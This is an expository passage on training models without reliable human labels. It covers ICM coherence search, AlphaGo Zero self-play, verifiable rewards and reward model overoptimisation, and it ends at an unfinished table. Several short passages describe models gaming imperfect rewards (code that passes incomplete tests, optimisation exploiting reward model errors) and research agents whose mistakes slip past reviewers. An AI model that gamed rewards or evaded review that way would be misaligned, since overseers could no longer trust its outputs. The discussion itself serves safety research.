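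For the same reason, a search cannot be expected to correct a systematic error in its trusted labels. If every birch moth in the trusted set is mislabelled "small", a program that repeats the mistake scores higher than one that labels every moth's size correctly, and a longer search is more likely to find the higher-scoring program.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI safety research. They focus on tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people judge with systematic errors. If agents learn to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such tasks.

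One of these tasks is combining evidence from many studies into an estimate of whether a system is safe. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their failures are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they share a blind spot. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, and someone has to judge how much those blind spots overlap. Collecting trusted labels for that judgement would be unsafe, because it would mean deploying powerful systems and waiting to see which ones caused harm.

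## Searching for labels that a pretrained model finds coherent

If a search needed no trusted labels, people could use it even on tasks that nobody can label reliably. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a search, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Like reversed supervision, ICM guesses labels for unlabelled items and keeps the guesses that score best, but its score comes from a pretrained language model and measures how well the labels fit together. The researchers then train that model on the best-scoring labels.

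### Scoring a set of labels

The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

To calculate one term, a program prompts the model with all the other items and their labels, followed by item xᵢ, and reads the probability that the model gives to the current label, yᵢ. Each label is easier to predict from the rest when the labels follow a single concept that the model represents, such as correct arithmetic, than when they are random.

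Labels that are all the same are easy to predict too, so the second part of the score counts contradictions. People write the rules for this. In mathematics problems, two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. In comparisons, response A cannot be better than response B while B is better than A. The overall score is

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

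where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

There are far too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM builds up one set of labels step by step:

1. Choose eight items and label them at random.
2. Draw another item, favouring unlabelled ones that a consistency rule links to a labelled item. The draw can also return to a labelled item, so the search can correct earlier mistakes.
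3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the pair with the best score.
5. If the overall score has risen, accept the change. If it has fallen by Δ, accept the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

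The last step comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad changes early on, which helps it escape from a poor start. Suppose a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Adding it lowers the score by 5.3, so the search accepts it 59% of the time at first, but only about 5% of the time after 100 steps. A label with a probability of 0.5 has only a 3% chance of being accepted even at the start. The search therefore tends to begin with labels to which the model gives a high probability.

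### Four arithmetic claims

Suppose the search has so far labelled "7 + 5 = 12" true, "7 + 5 = 13" false and "9 + 4 = 12" true. The last label is a mistake left over from the random start. The model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, so with α at 50 the score is −95.9.

The search now draws "9 + 4 = 13", and the model gives "true" the higher probability. That contradicts the label on "9 + 4 = 12", so the search compares the three consistent options. The probabilities here are invented and follow the order 7 + 5 = 12, 7 + 5 = 13, 9 + 4 = 13, 9 + 4 = 12.

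| "9 + 4 = 13" | "9 + 4 = 12" | Probabilities of the four labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −21.1 |
| False | False | 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 | −93.7 |
| False | True | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | −171.5 |

The first option has the highest score, which is also higher than the old score of −95.9, so the search accepts it and corrects a wrong label without access to any right answers.

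The penalty for contradictions can be too small to rule out a contradictory labelling. If the search labelled all four claims "true" and the model gave each label a probability of 0.95, mutual predictability would contribute −10.3 to the score. The two contradictory pairs would subtract only 4 points (the formula counts each pair in both orders), so the total would be −14.3, better than the correct labelling. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, which is why the search repairs them directly. Labelling all four claims "false" would break no rule, so the search has to rely on that pattern being harder for the model to predict than correct arithmetic.

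How well the search works depends on how many random labels it starts with. With none, the model had too little context about the task and performed close to chance. When Wen and colleagues labelled every item at the start, the search often got stuck. Starting with eight labels worked well, and even when all eight were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately on the one benchmark where they tried this.

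### Judging answers together

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give an example of why it can matter to judge answers as a set. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use mayonnaise and are split equally among four combinations: mustard or some other sauce on burgers, with ketchup or some other sauce on fries. On burgers, mustard is more common than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%, and on fries, ketchup is more common than mayonnaise by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most common pair, at 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

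Qiu and colleagues define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. To calculate it, they predict each answer from the ones before it, whereas ICM predicts each answer from all the others. Both scores are higher for mayonnaise here. Someone who puts it on fries always puts it on burgers, so each answer has a probability of 1 given the other, compared with 0.5 for mustard and ketchup.

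The two scores can also disagree. If only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both, that pair would have the lowest joint probability, but mutual predictability would still rank it first because each answer would predict the other perfectly. A set of labels can therefore score well because the labels predict one another, even if the model assigns the whole set a low probability. Qiu and colleagues mention that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circular support between beliefs. The example is extreme because it has only two questions, and it is unclear how often this happens with hundreds of items.

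### Three benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on some of Meta's Llama models that had only been pretrained. On GSM8K, the model had to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, it had to judge whether answers were true. On Alpaca, it had to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. The table gives the accuracy in per cent after training on each kind of label, and the best accuracy of a consistency probe.

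| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM | Consistency probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person per item) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

On the first two tasks, ICM's labels worked almost as well as the correct ones, although the gap on TruthfulQA was moderate with a smaller model. The researchers thought these results were suspiciously good, so they reran the experiments from a file without the correct labels. One of them also replicated the findings with separate code and a different model.

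On Alpaca, ICM beat the human labels by 2.5 points. Each training label came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes among four people. ICM could therefore have gained the 2.5 points by filtering out individual annotators' mistakes and personal preferences, as a majority vote would. The result is not evidence that the model judges helpfulness better than people do collectively, because people's collective judgement was the standard.

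The researchers also checked whether the models were simply robust to bad labels. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. The flipped labels worked substantially worse than ICM's, but in the weak-to-strong experiments, random flips did less harm than mistakes the student could reproduce. One possible reason is that Wen and colleagues put the labelled examples in the prompt for this check, and a prompt may hold too few examples for random errors to cancel out.

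### Guessing an author's gender

People could judge the items in these tasks reasonably well. Wen and colleagues also wanted a task that people do poorly, so they used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five people with extensive experience of reading and writing labelled 100 test pairs, and their estimated accuracy was 60%. ICM reached about 80%, roughly the same as training on correct labels.

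The correct labels came from the bloggers, who had stated their own gender. These were better human labels than the annotators' guesses, much as patients in the knee study could report pain that radiologists could not see. The model did track something that these annotators were bad at judging, but training on the bloggers' own reports worked just as well as ICM.

The search also seems to explain little of the model's advantage over human annotators. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained model was about 75% accurate when prompted without examples. That is well above the human annotators and 10 points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported for the same approach. Most of the advantage must therefore come from pretraining, presumably because the model had read a lot of text by authors whose gender was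 clear.

### An assistant without preference labels

The most ambitious test used Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Ordinary ICM needs every labelled item to fit in one prompt, which is impossible with long conversations, so Wen and colleagues used a variant that replaces prompting with training. The model first labelled every item. The researchers then divided the items into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, and used it to relabel the remaining group. Within each set of linked items, the label the model was most confident in determined the others. The researchers did this for every group and repeated the whole process several times.

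They applied this to 5,000 pairs of responses, with the task description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used the resulting labels to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then used reinforcement learning to train an assistant to earn high scores. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model based on high-quality human labels.

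A reward model that Anthropic uses in production gave both assistants about the same average score. The one trained with ICM did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding, perhaps because human labels are especially good on tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic probably trained the reward model on human preferences, in which case a high score means agreement with those preferences.

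With 5,000 pairs each, however, the reward model based on ICM was less accurate on average than the one based on human labels. On the two hardest test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In the first version of the paper, the researchers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that made less effective use of good human labels, and both the ICM-based reward model and the assistant beat their human-supervised counterparts.

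### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and they had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one poem contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer, but the instructions asked only which poem was better.

ICM did no better than chance. The researchers explain this by salience, which is how readily a model singles out one concept among those that fit the task. What a pretrained model has learned about good poems has nothing to do with the sun. The search may well have found a coherent set of labels based on some other quality of the poems. Nothing in the poems or the instructions could have shown that this was the wrong quality, and more unlabelled poems would not have helped.

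A few labels would have helped a great deal. If the hidden preference were one of 1,000 equally likely rules, such as "prefers the poem with the word *sun*" or "prefers the poem with the word *river*", identifying it would take about 10 bits. Each labelled pair supplies at most one bit, so ten well-chosen pairs could be enough. The model can certainly detect the word "sun", but it has no indication that the word matters.

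### Simpler methods and failed reproductions

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM are responsible for its results. They left out mutual predictability and tested the remaining ingredients separately and in combination:

- Put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Even wrong labels show the model the format of the task.
- Enforce the consistency rules on the model's own guesses.
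- Bootstrap, which means using the model's guesses from one round as the examples in the next round.
- Bootstrap using only the most confident guesses.

On Alpaca, the model's accuracy with one randomly labelled example was within a percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled ones. On GSM8K, it scored about 61% with random labels and 68% with correct ones, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that gap. After the researchers made the model's first guesses consistent, training on them almost matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

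So a good result on Alpaca or GSM8K is weak evidence for ICM in particular. Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of the method. In the comments on a post about the paper, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher mentoring a follow-up became more sceptical that mutual predictability was responsible for the method's results.

Both teams had compared these methods with fewer than 3,000 correct labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, and training on all of them raised accuracy by about 10 points. The simple methods gained much less from the extra items, and some fell to around 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale, but it could plausibly fall behind too, because a model's own labels can only bring out what it already represents, while correct labels keep adding information about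 the target.

They also could not reproduce ICM's results on two datasets, although they used the official code and confirmed the settings with Wen's team. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Stopping the search at either peak would have required correct labels to measure the accuracy.

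The search also takes a lot of computation, because each step has to recalculate the probability of every label so far. The number of model runs therefore grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least 33,000 runs, and labelling 2,560 takes at least 3.3 million. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four powerful chips, labelling 256 items took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

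The TruthfulQA result has a more basic flaw. The stated rule was that two different answers cannot both be true, but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiment grouped answers by their correct labels and required answers in the same group to receive the same label. Suppose someone asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and every answer listed is wrong. The grouping then requires the answers to be labeled either all true or all false. Since they name different cities, they can hardly all be true, so the model can label them all correctly without knowing the right city. Removing the correct labels from the file would not fix this if the groupings remained.

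ICM has worked for at least one other group. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) ran it on about 2,000 everyday moral judgements with four open models. Its labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, which matched or beat the results of training on human labels. On a second benchmark, it raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two events is more pleasant.

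The correct answers in both benchmarks were crowd workers' judgements, so accuracy means agreement with what those people thought, and a model can learn a lot about that from text. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM failed to affirm people's rights in 4.1% of 8,094 statements, compared with 12.0% for the same models asked directly. But the expected answer to each statement appears to be that people have the right in question, so a method that tends to give statements the same label could do well for that reason alone.

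### When something else is easier to find than the truth

The benchmarks that favour these methods are convenient in three ways: truth is about as salient as anything else in them, true and false items are equally common, and every question has an answer. Shrivastava and colleagues promised a follow-up on less convenient data, which Canavan and colleagues published as stress tests in February 2026. The stress tests used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which required too much compute.

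In one of these tests, the model was told that a professor favoured a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, so the professor's belief could conflict with the truth. This lowered accuracy far more than putting a solution in a different tense, which lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods. Labels that always match the professor's opinion are perfectly coherent, and they obey the consistency rules because the professor never endorses both solutions. ICM's score would not rank them below the correct labels unless correctness were easier for the model to predict.

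Another test used training data with few or no malicious examples, because people who monitor AI systems may have thousands of safe computer commands and few or no malicious ones. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less at ranking malicious commands above safe ones, where guessing scores 0.5. ICM would probably struggle too, because if 99 of 100 labels are "safe", the labels are already easy to predict, and changing the remaining one to "safe" makes them even easier to predict.

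Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. An ideal method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Every method without correct labels for the task was either about equally confident on both or only learned to tell the two subjects apart. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, adds that bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers correct. It had found a consistent pattern and labelled it as true, although the questions have no agreed answer.

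They tried combining many probes, in the hope that at least one would track the truth, and adding labelled examples from an easier task. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. These results are not direct evidence about ICM, whose extra components might make it more robust than bootstrapping, although those components made little difference on the easy benchmarks.

### What "unsupervised" leaves out

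Wen and colleagues describe ICM as working "without external supervision", which is accurate in that no annotator labels the items. But the model learned what truth and helpfulness are from text that people wrote, and people also chose the items, described the task and wrote the consistency rules.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the supervision is already present in what the model learned during pretraining, and they call the whole process semi-supervised. Their main guarantee needs labels as well. It applies to a method that chooses answers for being coherent and also for fitting N correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

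accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

where G is roughly twice the number of bits it takes to describe the true answers using the pretrained model. If describing them takes 100 bits and δ is 5%, then 10,000 correct labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, and 400 guarantee nothing. A better pretrained model makes the truth cheaper to describe, so fewer labels are needed. For methods with no labels at all, Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when they succeed.

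In *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, Lao (2026) makes a similar argument about models that learn from unlabelled images. Photographers decide what to put in the middle of the frame, and people decide which photographs belong in a dataset. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly centred tigers in standard poses, and one for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. Training methods add further assumptions. Some treat a picture and its mirror image as showing the same thing, which is sensible for cats but not for road signs. In one family of image models, performance fell when the training data included more pictures without a single central object.

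One could argue that every learning system involves human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is mostly a matter of words. Lao agrees that these choices are unavoidable but thinks researchers should therefore state them. Otherwise, they may credit a new method with what the model learned in pretraining. This seems to have happened with the blog posts, where ICM did better than people mostly because of what the model could already do before the search. Lao also notes that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than from people's habits.

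The human input to ICM comes from pretraining text rather than a set of labels. The people who wrote that text were not judging these particular items, so a model can avoid mistakes that annotators would make on them. The model can also inherit mistakes that are common in the text, and the consistency rules will not remove mistakes that satisfy them.

The ICM researchers accept in their post that the method does not remove the need for human input, because it gives people limited control over what the model does. They recommend checking whether the model has interpreted an instruction as intended. For the poems, people could easily do this with 20 labelled pairs. A method that had learned the preference would get all of them right, while guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. This check would not be possible for a task that nobody can judge, because there would be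 no labelled pairs.

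## Training on outcomes that can be checked: Go, mathematics and code

Some tasks have results that can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. Two Go players may disagree about whether a move was good, but anyone who knows the rules can work out who won a finished game. A model trained on results instead of opinions can discover winning moves that every expert would reject.

### From expert games to self-play

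In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, first learned from a kind of human label, the moves that experts had chosen in recorded games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's two networks. One learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to predict who would win from a given position, and a search used both networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

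Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only from the rules and from playing itself. In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

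The team also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in a database of human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This comparison is close to a controlled test of the plain claim.

A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The team rated it against earlier versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

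| Program | Used human games | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and hand-designed features. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. So starting from human moves doesn't keep a program at a human level if it goes on to learn from results.

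### How search produces better targets

For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The search therefore starts with moves the network gave a high probability and turns to others if the first ones lead to bad positions.

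Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%, but A loses a large group of stones five moves later. The simulations discover this and shift to B. If they end up trying A 300 times, B 1,200 times and C 100 times, the program's new targets for the three moves are 19%, 75% and 6%. Training then minimises

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of that result, πₐ is the target for move a, pₐ is the network's probability for it, and the last term keeps the network's weights small.

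The targets are usually better than the network's first choice because the search evaluates a move by the positions that follow it, where its consequences are easier to see. Once the network has learned to prefer B without searching, the next search can start from that preference and find a better move. If the network also misjudges the later positions, the search may select a bad move, but the program will then tend to lose those games, and the results will correct its estimates.

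The rules of Go define a win, and AlphaGo Zero used search to discover how to achieve one. It rediscovered many of professionals' standard corner sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. Human beginners learn early about ladders, a type of capturing sequence, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training. DeepMind soon extended the approach to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, as described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

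The gain is modest in one respect, because people had already specified the target exactly. But nobody knew most of what the rules implied, and no set of human labels contained that information.

### Rewards for mathematics and code

Language models can also train on results. A verifiable reward is a training score that a rule, a program or a proof checker computes, without a person judging the attempt. A program might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code on a set of tests. An attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

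In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i gets the weight

(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

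An answer key is usually still a set of human labels, but it doesn't specify the reasoning. Solutions with the same final answer earn the same reward, so a model may learn a method that nobody demonstrated. It may also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, or write code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that incomplete tests can reward unintended behaviour. Conversely, answer-matching rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

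Researchers can also use final answers to score intermediate steps. In Math-Shepherd, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, a model completes an unfinished solution several times. The latest step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer, so six out of eight gives 0.75. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly evaluates a move by what follows it.

### The dispute over new abilities

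Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use its old ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

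Suppose that before this training, a base model solves each of two problems on 1% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 50% of attempts and never solves the second. Its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 1% to 25%, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls from 92% to 50%. A test that measures only pass@1 would show the improvement but not that the model can no longer solve the second problem.

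Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts each, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva benchmark than its trained version did. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

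Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read a model's solutions to problems it had answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On AIME, the base model had found at least one valid solution to five of the six such problems they could assess. Results on code were similar, and code that passes every test is rarely a lucky guess.

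They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | One attempt, training problems | One attempt, new problems | 256 attempts, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model improved mainly on its training problems, so some of the later narrowing may come from repeating a small training set.

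In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on another benchmark, MATH500, with 256 attempts per problem (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The differences amount to a few problems, but they don't fit the claim that base models always score higher. In a published sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model also solved one that the base model did not.

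Yue and colleagues also argue from perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could easily have written them. This test covered only two problems. Overall, there is good evidence that training mostly made these models more reliable, but weaker evidence that the base model limits what such training can achieve.

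The weighting helps explain the pattern. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Yue and colleagues note that pretraining makes sensible attempts likely but also keeps the model close to what it already does. AlphaGo Zero had far fewer possible moves to explore and could start from random play.

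A model might get past this limit by learning from easier problems until it sometimes solves harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees with Yue and colleagues, and its title credits a curriculum, or planned order of training problems, with taking models beyond their base. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would do so, and they suggest better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment as ways forward. In their tests, training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its score at every number of attempts, but the new reasoning came from the stronger model.

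The distinction between reliability and new ability is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a solution needs 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in five billion attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. Before training, no practical number of attempts would have produced the solution, even though the model could already do every step.

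Unsolved problems would provide a clearer test, since a model can't have read the answers, but they have no answer key. A proof checker is a program that can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language without being given the proof in advance. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they had in mind. A proof in ordinary language needs expert readers or a model trained to judge proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 describes such a model, which assesses proofs for correctness, completeness and rigour. The model's standards come from people, and it can make mistakes.

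### Judging better than one can produce

Many tasks have no rule for checking the result, so developers train a reward model to predict which results people would prefer. A model trained this way can still surpass people if they judge results better than they produce them, as with the summaries that Cunningham described. For example, a model that searched for tunes a poor composer would like could produce one that the composer could never have written, whereas a model that imitated the composer's own tunes would have to recognise the mistakes in them to do any better.

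Suppose a program writes tunes whose quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge who picks the best of 100 will choose one about 2.5 above average. If the judge's scores contain random errors as large as the real differences in quality, the winning tune will score about 3.5 above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average, because half of its lead comes from random error. The noisy judge still picks a much better tune than the program usually writes.

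### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Random error reduces the benefit of searching for high scores, but other errors can make the search harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models to predict the results. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

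They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They fitted the gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

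where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for values up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the language model for moving away from that point had much the same effect as stopping early.

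The gold model always chose the answer it scored higher, so the labels contained no mistakes by its own standard. The small models went wrong because they had to generalise from a limited number of comparisons, and optimisation pushed the answers towards cases that the small models misjudged. Gao and colleagues show that independent random noise of the usual kinds would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so the fall must have another cause, such as systematic errors that optimisation can exploit.

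The experiment used the gold model as the standard, so it shows how one model's scores diverge from another's but can't show where people's own judgement would go wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fit these methods well when GPT-4's verdicts stood in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, and treats accurate scaling laws as a goal not yet reached.

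AlphaGo Zero could train for 40 days without learning to exploit its reward because the reward was for winning under the rules, which was the target itself. A mathematics answer key is slightly further from the target if people want sound reasoning as well as correct answers. Passing a few tests can be much further from what a programmer wants, and scoring well on a model of people's preferences may be further still from what people want. The wider the gap, the more likely hard optimisation is to find something that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

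### Information for a learner with limited computing power

AlphaZero's success seems to conflict with information theory. Its rules and training algorithm fit into a short program, but the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about chess. The data-processing inequality seems to imply that training could not have added that knowledge. The network also contains little information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, because a short program can produce the network by running the training again.

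Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They define information for an observer that can run only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among those programs, they choose the P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to describe the data using P

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can find in the data. The second term for the same program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random to the observer.

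For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 100-bit key into a million binary digits. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, so for them the digits contain only about 100 bits of information. To an observer with limited computing power, the digits look like nearly a million random bits. The calculation has made the digits unpredictable to that observer but has created almost no structure.

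Calculation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between 0 and 1. Each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours, and there are just 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

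- Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the final row almost perfectly, because the pattern is simple.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the outcome looked random to them.
- Under rule 54, they improved slowly and steadily, and they acquired far more structure than under the other two rules.

In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn about recurring shapes that move along the row and collide. Given enough computing power, a model that worked through the steps one at a time suddenly did better, and its description became much shorter. It had probably learned the rule itself. Knowing about the shapes is useful to a learner that lacks the computing power to calculate every step. Go players' concepts, such as ladders and influence, may be useful for the same reason, since nobody can calculate every possible game.

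None of this contradicts the classical theorems, which assume unlimited computing power. An observer who could work out every possible game could derive perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from AlphaZero's network. For everyone else, the network contains results that would take thousands of hours of computing to obtain. Computation only works out what the rules imply, so it can't supply a fact that they leave open.

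Finzi and colleagues also apply their argument to models that learn from human text. They quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. To predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may instead have chosen the murderer first and then written the clues. The model can therefore learn a kind of reasoning that the author did not use to write the text.

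They tested this idea with random sequences of eight symbols. For each sequence, a table gave the chance that one symbol would follow another. The program that produced the sequence used the full table, but the model received only some of the entries. To predict the sequence well, the model had to use the entries it had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program contained no method for estimating missing entries.

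This is a counterexample to the idea that a model can learn only what went into producing its data. What the model learns may not be useful, however. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, regardless of whether that structure is relevant to a particular task.

### What people still supply

Yang and colleagues organise the ways of training reasoning models into five levels, according to what people have to keep providing during training.

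| Level | Where feedback comes from | What people keep providing |
|---|---|---|
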